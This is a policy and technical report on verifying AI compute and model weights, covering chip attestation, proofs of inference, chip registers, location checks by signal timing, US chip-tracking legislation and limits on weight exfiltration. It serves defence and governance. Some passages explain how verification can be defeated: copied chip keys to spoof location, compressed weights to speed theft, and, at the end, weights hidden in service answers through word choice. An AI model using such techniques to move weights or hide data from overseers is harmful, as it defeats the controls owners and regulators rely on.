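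E may have a different concern, which is what A's server software does with E's records. If A keeps the program secret, E sees only its hash, which identifies the program but doesn't reveal whether the program sends the records back to A. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes two more protected programs, both open to inspection. The first compiles A's source code and signs a report that links the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. The second runs security checks on the same source and signs a report that links the source's hash to the results. By matching the hashes, E learns that the program in its building came from code that passed the checks, without seeing the code.

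Imamura has tested the second part with a tool that scans Python code for security flaws. The same method could audit model weights directly. But A could run twenty audits and show E only the best one, so E should say beforehand which audit it will accept.

### Checking a fine-tuning job afterwards

Large training jobs are harder to protect this way because they can involve many machines and several kinds of chip. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the job run on ordinary hardware and check samples of it later.

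Suppose E sends its data to A and pays A to fine-tune M on it. E wants to know that A used all the data, but A won't let E see the weights. A divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of M's layers for a few steps. It saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends E their hashes. After training ends, E picks some blocks at random. A protected processor at A's site recalculates those blocks from the saved numbers and reports to E whether the results match the saved ones. A can't predict which blocks E will choose, and it can't change the saved numbers afterwards without changing their hashes.

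Training Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on 2,048 examples took 115 seconds normally and 128 to 147 seconds with the recording, an increase of 11 to 28 per cent. The records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes. Checking one block took 30 to 122 seconds. Larger blocks needed less recording but took longer to check.

If a provider had falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing it. As with re-running parts of A's original training, they would probably miss a single false block. Jin and colleagues advise clients to aim their checks at whatever worries them most. For example, to make sure that A used the right data, E could check the first layers, where the data enters the model, at every step.

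Jin and colleagues applied the check to a model's answers. With bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the check had to allow for such large rounding errors that an attacker could hide changes within the allowance. A more precise format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which made the checks reliable.

### Proofs without a trusted chip

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication takes much less work than doing it.

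Suppose a provider multiplies a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports the result as (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to boil each table down to a single column:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second table | 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 | 28 and 38 |
| First table, using 28 and 38 | 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 | 104 and 236 |
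| Reported result | 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 and 43 × 2 + 50 × 3 | 104 and 236 |

The last two rows agree. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the final number would have been 239 and the check would have failed. The check saves no work on tables this small, but for tables of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, the full calculation would take 125 billion multiplications and the check only 75 million.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses more elaborate checks of this general kind to prove every step from the prompt to the answer. The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to particular weights, so the checker doesn't need the weights. For 4,096 tokens of text and a model with 32 billion weights, one AI chip produced the proof in 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

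Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cited a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model less than a quarter of that size. At Solberg's speed, a provider still wouldn't prove every answer, but it could prove the ones that a customer or court disputes.

Solberg's proofs have two drawbacks for A. First, they cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. For the 32-billion-weight model, this version and the ordinary one picked the same most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. Second, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. The proofs therefore suit models whose weights are already public.

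Solberg compares *Sable* with Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. But by default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token. Neither system requires anyone to trust a chip maker.

Checking a sample of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate number. The checker picks one number in the output at random, recalculates it from the numbers that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the process back to the prompt. Preparing the evidence takes milliseconds. In experiments that included Llama-2-7B, no model with very different behaviour passed. But the method doesn't prove that the answer is exactly right, and it might miss a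 small change to the model.

Karvonen and colleagues test which model a provider is running by checking its answers. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the provider and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance. The checker then runs the model on the provider's answer and sees which tokens it would have chosen. When the provider is honest, over 98 per cent of the tokens match. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a full model from one compressed to 4 bits per weight, and it added no overhead for the provider. The test requires M's weights, which A has but D's customers don't. A could buy answers from D like any other customer and find out whether D was serving a cheaper, compressed M.

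| Method | What it can show | Extra cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on B200 chips | A genuine chip was running approved software | About 1 to 3 per cent, if well configured | The chip makers |
| Solberg's full proof | Certain weights produced this exact answer | 41 to 50 times the running time | Mathematics and a published hash |
| Anchuri and colleagues' sampling | The provider didn't use a very different model | Milliseconds per answer | Experiments showing that such models fail |
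| Karvonen and colleagues' comparison | The provider didn't noticeably change the model | None for the provider | Its own copy of the weights |

A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied models that score other models' answers, where the scores might determine payments. They swapped the details around a generic proof in six ways, and the proof still passed every time. Their own proof also covers the request, the model and the settings. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, it took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

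None of the three alternatives to attestation shows who computed the answer or where. F could run its copy of M on rented chips and still produce a valid proof that M's weights generated the entire answer.

### A new owner, the same report

If a rival of A buys E and takes over management of the servers without moving them, the chips, the software and M's hash stay the same. The broker therefore receives the same kind of report and keeps renewing the key. Attestation identifies a device and its software, but it doesn't show who owns the building, who gives orders to the operator or whether there is a readable copy of M elsewhere. It also wouldn't help C find a customer's ultimate parent under the Commerce Department's November rule.

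*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the report doesn't contain a location either. Location affects how far the rest of the report can be trusted, because researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some current protections. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel and AMD both say these products aren't designed to stop active tampering with the hardware. That limit is reasonable when a large cloud company guards the machines and the customer mostly fears the company's software. It is less reassuring for A, because the machines are in E's building. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

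Rezabek and colleagues propose tying a protected machine to a known cloud provider. Many servers contain a second security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, which separately records the software the machine started. The cloud provider certifies this chip, so its reports show that the machine belongs to that provider. The protected software collects a report from each chip and compares the measurements that should appear in both. This stops a dishonest operator from running the software on a machine at home and presenting a report from a respectable data centre. The researchers built a version on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but AMD's processors didn't yet record enough about running software for the design to work.

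The design assumes that the cloud provider won't attack its own machines, and the researchers argue that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That argument is plausible for D, but it doesn't help A with E, because E would be vouching for the security of its own building. If A is worried about physical tampering, it could refuse to release M to E's machines and offer E access through D. Measuring how long signals take to reach a machine could give its rough location without relying on the owner's word.

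### The chip maker in the Crown's place

A chain of certificates has to end with a signature that nobody else vouches for. Here the chain ends at NVIDIA's root certificate, much as a chain of title in English land law ended at a Crown grant. A's broker accepts that certificate because NVIDIA made the chip and knows which key it put inside.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three NVIDIA services: one publishes the correct measurements, one checks reports against them, and one lists revoked certificates. A can do the checking on its own computers, but the correct measurements still come from NVIDIA. A broker can also depend on two chipmakers at once. Intel's verification service passes the evidence from NVIDIA's chips to NVIDIA, and Intel warns that its service will return no result if NVIDIA's is unavailable. An outage when E's key is due for renewal could therefore prevent E from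 renewing it.

Trusting NVIDIA includes trusting a design that outsiders can't fully inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a test that read about four million locations in the control area of an H100 with its protection on. Nearly all returned zero, as they should, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has published nothing that explains what those locations are for. The researchers asked the company to publish an explanation.

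A false root would do far more harm here than at Breamore, where it affected one priory's claims. Anyone who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a simulated chip as genuine, and every broker that trusted NVIDIA might send decryption keys to the simulated chip. A government could try to do the same by ordering NVIDIA to sign a false certificate. Other countries might therefore hesitate to rely on an American company's certificates when checking whether the United States is complying with an agreement.

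Unlike the Crown, which could give Mary a field, NVIDIA can't give E any right to M. NVIDIA's certificate is a root of trust for evidence about the machine, while E's right to use M comes from its contract with A.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which maker to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but puts the weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one maker's protection could leak them. Full mathematical proofs don't require trusting the chip maker, but they can't replace attestation in E's building. To produce a proof there, E's machines would need M's weights in readable form, and without protected hardware E could copy them.

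## Could AI chips be registered, located and counted?

A's key broker can check E's servers because E connects them to the broker and asks for a key, but the owner of a hidden cluster would never ask. So finding out how many AI chips a company or country has requires a list of them and some way to tell when the list is wrong.

Chips are easier to register than weights because each one is a separate object, and recent Nvidia chips have a built-in key that can identify them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so officials could register new chips before they reached a buyer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such a register as feasible in the near term and compares it to the accounts countries keep of their nuclear material.

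Enforcement is harder for chips than for land, which stays within the same court's jurisdiction. A chip can leave the country overnight, and a court at its destination may not recognize the register. Chips also break and become obsolete, so the register has to record their destruction as well as their sale.

### What an entry would contain

Suppose C runs some of B's chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The entry for one chip might look like this:

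| Field | Example | Who reports it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | The public key that matches the chip's secret key | Chip maker | Send the chip a random number to sign |
| Owner | B | Seller and buyer | Invoices, payments, notices of loans |
| Operator | C | B and C | Operating contract, power bills |
| Site | Hall 3, Johor | C | Visit the hall or time the chip's reply |
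| Transfers | Maker to server company in March; server company to B in May | Both parties to each sale | Compare the two reports |
| Destruction | None so far | Owner and recycler | Inspect the remains |

A chip must be identified by its cryptographic key, because anyone can print a serial number on a label. In the Super Micro case, fake servers allegedly reappeared with false serial numbers for an inspection. If the inspector had asked each server to sign a random number, a fake without a working chip could not have done it.

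If the seller and buyer both report each chip sale, the two reports can be checked against each other, like the halves of a medieval agreement that a scribe cut in two. If the reports differ, at least one is wrong. But they will still match if the seller and buyer agree to tell the same lie.

Without the last field, an owner could report a working chip as scrap and then use it in secret. A recycler's certificate helps only if the recycler is honest, so inspectors would want to see at least a sample of the scrapped chips.

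The entry doesn't name the people who use the chip. Cloud customers can change by the hour, and C's billing records are a better place to look for them. F could therefore run its copy of M on one of C's chips without appearing in the register.

### Who keeps the register, and who pays for a false entry?

Nvidia is one candidate to keep the register. It makes most of the chips and already certifies their keys, but it earns money from every sale, including sales to buyers who later smuggle the chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that the company grew rich without knowing where its chips went. The US Commerce Department has less reason to ignore smuggling, but other countries may not want to send it a list of their computers.

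*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an internationally coordinated body to which chip factories, designers and suppliers would report how many chips they made, what the chips could do and who bought them. Inspectors would carry out scheduled and surprise audits, comparing these reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Someone who wanted to hide chips would need to falsify several sets of records, kept by people with different interests.

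Some parties need to see only part of the register. A lender to B needs to know whether B owns certain chips and whether it has already pledged them. A foreign government may need only national totals and the results of inspections. Inspectors need exact addresses only for the sites they visit. C could also commit to its full inventory by putting a hash of it in a public log, then reveal only the entries that inspectors pick at random.

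The international aircraft register under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty on financing mobile equipment, shows one way to assign liability for errors. Lenders record their interests in aircraft and engines, identified by manufacturers' serial numbers. Registration determines which lender has priority but does not guarantee who owns the aircraft. The registrar must compensate people for losses caused by its own errors, but not for losses caused by false information that a user supplied.

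A similar rule would suit lenders to chip owners, since lenders could insure against the remaining risk. It wouldn't help a government that relied on a false declaration about 50,000 chips, because no payment can undo a secret training run. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter false declarations. The keeper could also bar offenders from buying new chips, which would hurt a cloud company far more than most fines.

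There is little reason to go further and make registration confer ownership, as the Torrens system does for land, because the buyer in the Super Micro case seems to have owned the servers it allegedly diverted.

### Counting chips in person

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) describes two ways to check a register. Inspectors can visit the chips, or the chips can prove their location remotely.

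Inspections could begin at once if governments agreed to them. Each country would declare its data centres with AI chips, count the chips and keep the list up to date. Inspectors would then visit and ask to see a random sample.

Suppose C has declared 10,000 chips at Johor and secretly sold 500 of them. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that C can't produce. If C has sold only 50, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the inspectors would need to check about 600 chips to get back to 95 per cent. The chips' keys also prevent C from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites.

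C could still move chips out the day after a visit and bring them back before the next one. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras and guarded perimeters, which have a precedent in nuclear weapons treaties. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer buildings so that inspectors have fewer sites to watch. Owners would keep their chips, and customers could still use them over a network.

A sample from C's list can show that chips are missing from the hall, but it can't reveal chips that were never on the list. A government would need informants, power records or its own spies to find those. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centres would work well enough on its own, although it might succeed for sites with more than 50,000 chips. AI chips look much like other computers from a distance, and a country could split a large cluster among several small buildings. Scher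 and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory.

### Timing a reply

The remote method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since the signal had to go both ways,

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

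Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that takes 1 millisecond therefore comes from at most about 100 kilometres away. For a landmark in Singapore, the results would mean the following:

| Fastest reply | Greatest distance over fibre | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby Indonesian islands |
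| 8 milliseconds | 800 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Johor with a slow connection, or Shenzhen |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a signal from Singapore over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. Only a fast reply reveals much about a chip's location, because it proves that the chip is close. Even with the fastest reply in the table, the chip could be in any of three countries.

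In practice the bound is looser, because cables take detours, messages wait at routers, and the chip needs time to sign. If C's chip in Johor takes 5 milliseconds to sign and the network takes 1, the test shows only that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark, although it may be 30 kilometres away. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the delay. Using several landmarks in different directions narrows the area further. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. This raises the limit for an 8-millisecond reply to 1,200 kilometres, which still excludes mainland China.

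Researchers have long used network delays to locate computers on the internet. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye et al., 2006) reported median errors below 25 kilometres in Western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the computers in the study belonged to owners who weren't trying to hide them.

A determined smuggler could try to copy the chip's secret key into a cheap computer in Johor. If that worked, the computer could answer in a couple of milliseconds while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. The trick works only if the key leaves the chip, because forwarding each question to Shenzhen would be too slow and the random number prevents the chip from signing answers in advance.

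Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably couldn't protect their keys from the most capable states. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A small tamper-proof processor attached to an existing chip might take one to two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and install. Trying to open the processor could destroy the chip. But technicians need physical access to a chip to attach the processor, so someone has to find the chip first.

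Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who benefits from it. A server that never leaves Johor can run all day for a customer in Shenzhen while still responding quickly and accurately to every location check.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the tool lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could also indicate which country each chip is in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use it. The tool is free, and Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to fight smuggling.

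EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. It combines technical data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. Running software on this many chips shows that the idea is practical, but not how often the software gets a location wrong or how well it works against an owner who is trying to fool it. The number is small beside Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI alone.

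The tool may be most useful for showing which chips have stopped reporting, since a smuggled chip will probably stop. But chips also stop reporting when they break, when a network fails or when they are stored as spares. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were not reporting in an ordinary week, investigators would have 1,000 cases to explain, and the theft of 200 chips could go unnoticed among them. One remedy is to require the operator to give a reason for each chip that isn't reporting and to produce the chip at the next inspection.

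Nvidia can press cloud companies to cooperate because they want its next chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that providers there must join the monitoring programme to become official partners. This pressure doesn't work on a company that plans to smuggle its chips and then close down.

### Chips sold before the register

Even a perfect system for new chips would not cover existing ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips would be enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

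England still has unregistered land too, but it shows up as a gap on the map. Anyone can see that a field between two registered farms exists and belongs to somebody. A chip register has no map, so an unregistered chip leaves no visible gap.

The best available check on chips sold before the register opened is to compare the makers' sales records with what owners declare. Suppose the makers sold 10 million AI chips before then. Owners declare 8.9 million, and recyclers can prove that they destroyed another 600,000, which leaves 500,000 unexplained. Some may be in forgotten storerooms or may have been scrapped without a record, but 500,000 chips could also fill ten secret data centres with 50,000 each.

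Nuclear inspectors faced much the same problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, the government gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material. The list included highly enriched uranium, but the government didn't reveal that much of the uranium had come from bombs.

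Measuring the declared uranium was easier than judging whether there was more. To do the latter, inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, calculated how much it could have produced and compared this with the declaration. The figures didn't match at first, so the inspectors had to examine the plant's records and leftover uranium more closely. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the bombs had existed and gave the inspectors wider access to people and sites. That September, the agency reported that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

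"Consistent" is weaker than "complete" because the calculation had a margin of error. The process also took nearly two years, even though the government, by the end, wanted the inspectors to believe it. In its original declaration, the government seems to have given the right quantity but concealed the history, so a correct inventory doesn't mean its owner has been candid about everything else.

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units that can be identified individually. But factories have sold them, through server makers and brokers, to buyers in many countries. Inspectors in South Africa dealt with one government and one main plant. Chip inspectors would need sales records from several companies, and those records may show only the first buyer.

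A register could cover more of the old chips if owners had a reason to declare them. Registration could be triggered by a sale, as with land in England, or by a warranty repair or software update. An amnesty might bring in owners who didn't know the chips they bought were smuggled. None of these measures would persuade someone who had hidden chips on purpose to declare them.

Chips, unlike land, become obsolete, so if every new chip is registered at the factory, the unregistered ones will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. They still matter in the meantime. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a company could add old unregistered chips to its registered ones and push a training run over a legal limit without the regulator knowing. The same paper argues that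 spreading training across many sites wastes some of the chips' power. Anyone hiding a large run this way therefore needs more chips, which are hard to get if the register covers most of them.

### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some chip tracking. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. It includes three chip bills, one of which is the Chip Security Act (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so this one will probably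 become law in some form.

The tracking requirement became looser as it moved through Congress. The version published by the US House of Representatives in August 2025 required every exported AI chip to allow location verification. The version that Representative Huizenga proposed in June 2026, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), instead asks for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department could choose among

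- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site,
- periodic statements by an American-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for,
- timed replies to a landmark server, and
- other methods that give significant confidence.

Commerce would have a year to issue the final rule and could vary the requirements by region and company. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to vouch for its own chips, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept secure control of them from operation to disposal. A little-known local company might have to accept visits or timed replies.

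The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of exported chips and demand the information for it from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding them. This is the closest thing in the bill to a chip register, but Commerce doesn't have to create it, and it wouldn't cover chips in the United States. The record would have to include each chip's location and current end user but not its owner, although Commerce could check ownership separately. The December wording may differ on any of these points.

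Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to several of these choices but admits to having no legal experience. The critique concerns the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The first deadline had also been extended from 180 days to a year, and better mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The objection about surprise is the most serious, because a smuggler would need time to fill a warehouse with convincing fakes. Commerce could still provide for surprise visits in the final rule, since the bill doesn't forbid them.

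The June text is also weaker than the March text on reporting. The March text required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could no longer confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may" require such reports but doesn't have to. Without them, Commerce might not learn that a company had lost track of a chip.

Supporters argue that Commerce's present methods are inadequate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a newspaper report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips into China in three months of 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, replied in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

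Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which is based on conversations, with nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

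No treaty in force requires a register of AI chips. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues published a draft agreement under which countries would put all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The draft treaty needs stronger security than the American bill because it is aimed at governments rather than smugglers. A state with billions to spend might be able to extract a key from a chip even if a smuggler couldn't, but the bill's June text doesn't direct Commerce to require any physical change to the hardware.

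### Secrets, sabotage and sovereignty

Cloud companies reasonably fear that a register would reveal their plans. A competitor who saw C's entries could work out how fast C was growing and perhaps which customer had just expanded. Restricting who can read the register and collecting less information both reduce this risk. For example, timed replies can show that a chip is somewhere in southern Malaysia without revealing which building it is in. An insider could still leak the entries, so the register's keeper would need better security than most government databases have.

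A list of addresses would also help anyone who wanted to bomb the sites or cut their power. The largest data centres are easy to see from space, so registering them reveals little. For smaller ones, the host country could keep the exact addresses to itself and open the sites to inspectors on request.

Some customers worry about what else the tracking software might do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips and pointed to American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. The June text of the bill offers some reassurance, because it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring either, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers. A foreign buyer who wanted a firm promise would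 need both an outright ban on kill switches and software that independent experts could inspect.

Foreign governments may also object to an American agency checking equipment in their territory. Under the June text, Commerce must be flexible where local privacy or data laws interfere. That may satisfy Malaysia, but probably not China, whose government had already condemned the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The exemption for chips inside the United States makes the scheme harder to defend as anything other than an American export control. An agreement to limit AI development would need the same rules for both sides, including letting Chinese inspectors count chips in the United States.

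It would also have to include chips that American companies didn't design. Huawei's chips don't appear in Nvidia's records and don't run Nvidia's software. If buyers dislike tracking, some will choose untracked chips. To address this, the June text lets Commerce waive the rules if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave too many untracked foreign chips for other export powers to deal with. A waiver would protect Nvidia's sales but leave its chips untracked. Counting chips at the factory would avoid that choice, provided China also let inspectors into its factories.

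## Could anyone prove that no other copy of the weights exists?

Inspectors can count new chips because every chip has to come out of a factory, and if C secretly sells 500 chips, its racks will have 500 gaps. Making a new copy of M takes only a disk and a copy command, and it removes nothing from A's storage. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that a skilled intruder can take a model's weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know.

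Unlike a land register, a register of models could be accurate and still miss a copy. It could list M's hash and the copies that A, C, D and E have declared, but F's copy, which has the same hash, would appear only if F declared it. To prove that F had no copy, somebody would have to search every disk in the world, including hidden ones. The result would go out of date as soon as anyone with access to M copied it again.

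A can prove something narrower, which is how much data could have left the places where it keeps M.

### How long a theft takes

Suppose M has a trillion weights and A stores each one in a byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move it in about 13 minutes. If A limits all outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, the same file takes about 116 days.

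A thief doesn't need an exact copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small Qwen model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired the damage by training it on a billion more tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent as many as in its original training. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell by 1.6 per cent. Companies normally compress models less than this because they need them to run quickly straight away, whereas a thief can spend time on repairs.

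The paper puts the possible reduction at 16 to 100 times, but the upper end is much less certain. That figure is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in larger models, which doesn't show that the repaired models would work well. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which got much less retraining, scored 48.5 per cent on the exam at 1.52 bits per weight. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

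Brown and colleagues also give the thief's probability of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the probability that the owner notices the theft on any given day and T is the number of days the transfer takes. The table uses an invented p of 1 per cent. M already uses only 8 bits per weight, so cutting that to 1 bit makes M eight times smaller.

| Version of M | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 kilobytes per second | Thief's chance at the slower speed |
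|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 116 days | 31 per cent |
| 1 bit per weight | 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 14 days | 86 per cent |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 12.5 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 35 hours | 99 per cent |

A limit that looks safe for the full file may therefore be far too high. At the faster speed, the theft is over before anyone could react, whatever the file's size.

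### Putting a limit on the risk

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the argument for limiting outflow. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, however clever the attack. Suppose A's meters show that 9 gigabytes have left a storage site since M arrived there. This rules out every version of M in the table having left over the network, though it doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

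Strict limits are harder to apply where customers use the model. At 100 kilobytes per second, about 8.6 gigabytes can leave in a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service generates ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so the limit would allow fewer than 300,000 users. Images and voice need much more data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests using the fact that text compresses better than weights. The most capable model would send out only a few bits at a time to answer a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

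Keeping M at fewer sites also lowers the chance of an undetected leak. If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of one in a year, twenty sites have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one, and two sites have about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent is a guess, because nobody can count undetected leaks, but the comparison holds for any small number. This supports the suggestion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to keep weights at a few sites that outsiders can check.

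A can protect its backups by encrypting them and splitting the key. Suppose the key is 7. A picks another secret number, 4, and gives three managers the results of 7 + 4 × 1, 7 + 4 × 2 and 7 + 4 × 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two managers can work out that the results rise in steps of 4 and count back to 7. One manager alone learns nothing, because with 11 the key could be any number, depending on the step. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. A thief would have to corrupt two managers to get the key. Splitting the key doesn't protect a running copy, which is already decrypted.

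Access logs record each time somebody decrypts M, on which machine and for how long. Investigators can then examine each recorded occasion. A dishonest administrator could omit an entry, so A should have the key software write the log and send the entries to someone outside the administrator's control.

With all these measures, A could claim that no full copy has left these two sites over their networks, unless the meters or logs are wrong. A lender might accept that claim, but a rival government might not, because A chose the meters and they don't detect an employee carrying out a copy on a disk.

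### What developers promise

Much of the current thinking goes back to a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defined five levels of security: level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels describe how hard the weights would be to steal, and even level 5 wouldn't show that nobody had copied them before the defences went in.

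Developers have adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun restricting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights and requiring two people to authorise access. These protections were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security comparable to specific RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities.

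There is little public evidence about whether developers keep such promises, and most of it comes from the developers, including the security descriptions that California's SB 53 requires. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the labs' actual security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects labs to move the weights into data centres. One talk is weak evidence about a whole industry, but if the speaker is right, each of those laptops holds a complete copy that a meter at the data centre would not detect.

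A rival who learned how A trained M could build a similar model without copying M. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways a lab can lose the know-how behind a model, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A popular service might send out a terabyte of text a day, as much data as M itself. A thief who controls one of the servers could hide M in the answers, a technique called steganography. Where "big" and "large" would both fit, the server could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Customers would notice nothing, but an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect the answers and decode them.

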